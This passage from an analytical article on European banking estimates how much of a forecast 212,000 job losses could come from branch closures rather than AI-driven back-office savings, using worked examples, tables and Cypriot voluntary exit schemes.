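Central services have no equivalent of the 12-week consultation with local people, and nobody outside the bank has to approve a smaller mortgage-processing department.

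### An example with 600 posts

Suppose a bank closes 100 branches with six employees each and introduces AI that saves 3,000 processing staff 20% of their working time. Each change frees the equivalent of 600 full-time employees.

The closures remove 600 posts from the branches, and the bank knows where each one is and when it will end. It may create 60 posts in neighbouring branches that take over the customers, which would reduce the net loss to 540, but it can still count both the posts removed and the posts created.

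The AI saves each processor one day of work a week, but the bank has to combine those days into whole jobs before it can cut any posts. In the table, the processors work in separate teams of equal size, each handling its own type of file, and each team loses only whole posts.

| People per team | Number of teams | Time saved per team, in posts | Posts the bank can remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 750 | 0.8 | 0 |
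| 6 | 500 | 1.2 | 500 |
| 10 | 300 | 2.0 | 600 |

With teams of four, the bank saves 600 posts' worth of time but cannot remove anybody. If it trains people to handle several types of file and merges the teams into groups of 12, each group saves 2.4 posts. The bank can then remove two posts from each of the 250 groups, or 500 in total. But this reorganisation requires training and new managers, and can take longer than introducing the AI.

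A growing workload also reduces the number of posts the bank can cut. If the number of files grows by 10% in the meantime, the bank needs 2,640 processors (3,000 × 1.1 × 0.8), so it can remove at most 360 posts, even with perfect organisation. The 100 closed branches, by contrast, would stay closed even if the remaining ones had a busier month.

The bank can also cut the 600 posts over several years by not replacing processors who leave. It would then be hard to tell which departures were due to AI. When the bank closes branches, it can link every lost post to a site, even if the employee moves to another job.

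### Where the two kinds overlap

#### Staff who move to remote advice

A bank that closes a branch may move some of its advisers to video or telephone work, where AI can later take over part of the job. Suppose 60 people work in ten branches that close. Forty leave and 20 become remote advisers. Two years later, an AI voice agent handles the simple calls and the bank cuts eight of those 20 posts. Closures then account for 40 of the 48 lost posts, and AI for eight.

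A report on the closures might count all 60 branch posts as lost, and a later report on AI might add the eight, giving a total of 68, which is more people than ever worked in the branches. The eight later losses also had two causes, because the closures moved these people into work that AI could do. Such cases are likely to become more common, since AI already answers simple calls at several European banks.

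#### Office work inside branches

Some branch employees spend much of their day on paperwork, such as scanning identity documents, preparing loan files or correcting customers' records. If software takes over this work and a branch goes from six people to five, the statistics show one fewer branch employee, even though the tasks were back-office ones.

Closures can also remove central-services jobs. A bank with 100 fewer branches needs fewer people to manage its buildings, organise cash deliveries and support its branch computers. These jobs would have disappeared even without AI, although they are in the departments where Morgan Stanley expects AI to have the greatest effect.

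#### Voluntary exit schemes in Cyprus

The causes of job losses can be hard to separate after people have left, as in Cyprus. The newspaper Philenews reported in December 2026 that more than 2,000 employees left the country's banks between 2022 and 2026, most of them through voluntary exit schemes. It named both digitalisation and mergers as causes. Four banks ran six exit schemes in 2026, and staff numbers were due to fall by about 400 over the year.

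The banks based eligibility mainly on age and length of service. Eurobank's scheme, which included the bank's insurance companies, was open to permanent staff aged 35 or over with at least five years' service. Bank of Cyprus ran a smaller scheme in June for people over 55 or with at least 25 years' service. It aimed for up to 40 departures and approved 51. A teller and a payments clerk of the same age could both apply, so the number of departures does not show which work the bank no longer needed.

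The bank might also have to move people afterwards. If 30 of the 51 worked in branches and it wanted to cut only 20 branch posts, ten people from the back office could fill the ten remaining branch vacancies. The 30 departures would look like branch losses, but ten of the posts removed would be in the back office.

Cypriot banks cut 259 jobs in 2025 without closing any of their 193 branches, according to SigmaLive. Over 13 years, however, they lost both 3,020 jobs and 229 branches, according to CBN, which used the banking association's annual reports. Neither these totals nor the ECB's show how many of the jobs were in branches.

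### How much of the 212,000 could come from closures?

A rough estimate of these job losses depends on how many branches close by the end of 2030 and how many jobs each closure removes. If the EU's total of 122,889 branches keeps falling by 2.6% a year, about 15,300 will close in five years. At the faster pace of 2017 to 2022, about 28,600 would close.

The number of jobs lost per closure is less certain. Six is close to both the long-run EU ratio and Santander's figure for roles at risk. Three would be reasonable if banks close smaller branches or find other work for half the staff. The percentages in the table are shares of the 212,000 job losses Morgan Stanley forecasts.

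| Yearly fall in branches | Closures by the end of 2030 | Jobs lost at 3 per closure | Jobs lost at 6 per closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6%, as in 2025 | 15,300 | 46,000 (22%) | 92,000 (43%) |
| 5.2%, as in 2017–2022 | 28,600 | 86,000 (40%) | 171,000 (81%) |

The 2025 figures suggest that six jobs lost per branch closure is too high an estimate. About 3,300 branches closed in the EU that year, while bank staff fell by about 17,000. At six jobs per closure, branches alone would have lost 19,800, so banks would have had to add staff elsewhere. At three per closure, branches would account for about 9,900 of the lost jobs and the rest of the industry for about 7,000.

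The faster pace of closures also seems unlikely. Banks have already closed many of the branches they could most easily do without, and closures have slowed in the EU and Britain. Closures could speed up again if more mergers go ahead. Italian banks have several takeover bids under way, and merging banks could close branches that are still busy.

The largest uncertainty is that the EU figures and the forecast cover different banks. The EU's banks employ 2.13 million people and the 35 lenders in the forecast employ 2.12 million, but the similarity is a coincidence. The EU total includes thousands of small savings and cooperative banks and excludes Britain and Switzerland. The 35 lenders include large international groups with many employees in Asia or in investment banking. The table assumes that the 35 lenders have as many branches per employee as the average EU bank, which is probably too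 many. If they had two-thirds as many branches per employee, the first row would fall to between 31,000 and 61,000 jobs, or 14% to 29% of the forecast.

Including British branch closures would not change the result much. If British banks kept closing branches at 2026's pace of 314 a year and cut jobs at Santander's rate of 6.6 per branch, they would remove about 10,400 branch posts in five years, equal to 5% of the forecast job losses. Several of the larger banks have promised to stop closures for part of that time.

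Closures at the recent pace could therefore account for roughly 15% to 45% of the 212,000 jobs, though probably less than a third. EMARKETER's *Will AI cost Europe's banking sector 200,000 jobs?* also cites restructuring after mergers, such as at UBS, which had cut more than 15,000 employees since it took over Credit Suisse in 2023. If the forecast includes such cuts, AI accounts for fewer of the losses not caused by branch closures.

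Even so, most of the forecast depends on cuts to jobs outside the branches. Total bank employment in the EU fell by 0.8% in 2025 from all causes. At that rate, it would be only 4% lower after five years. To reach 10%, job losses outside the branches would have to speed up considerably.

Branch closures make the forecast easier to reach. If they remove between 1.4% and 4.3% of all staff, other cuts have to account for the remaining 5.7% to 8.6%. A bank with half its staff in central services and a 23% labour saving there would need to convert between half and three-quarters of that saving into job cuts, compared with 87% without closures.
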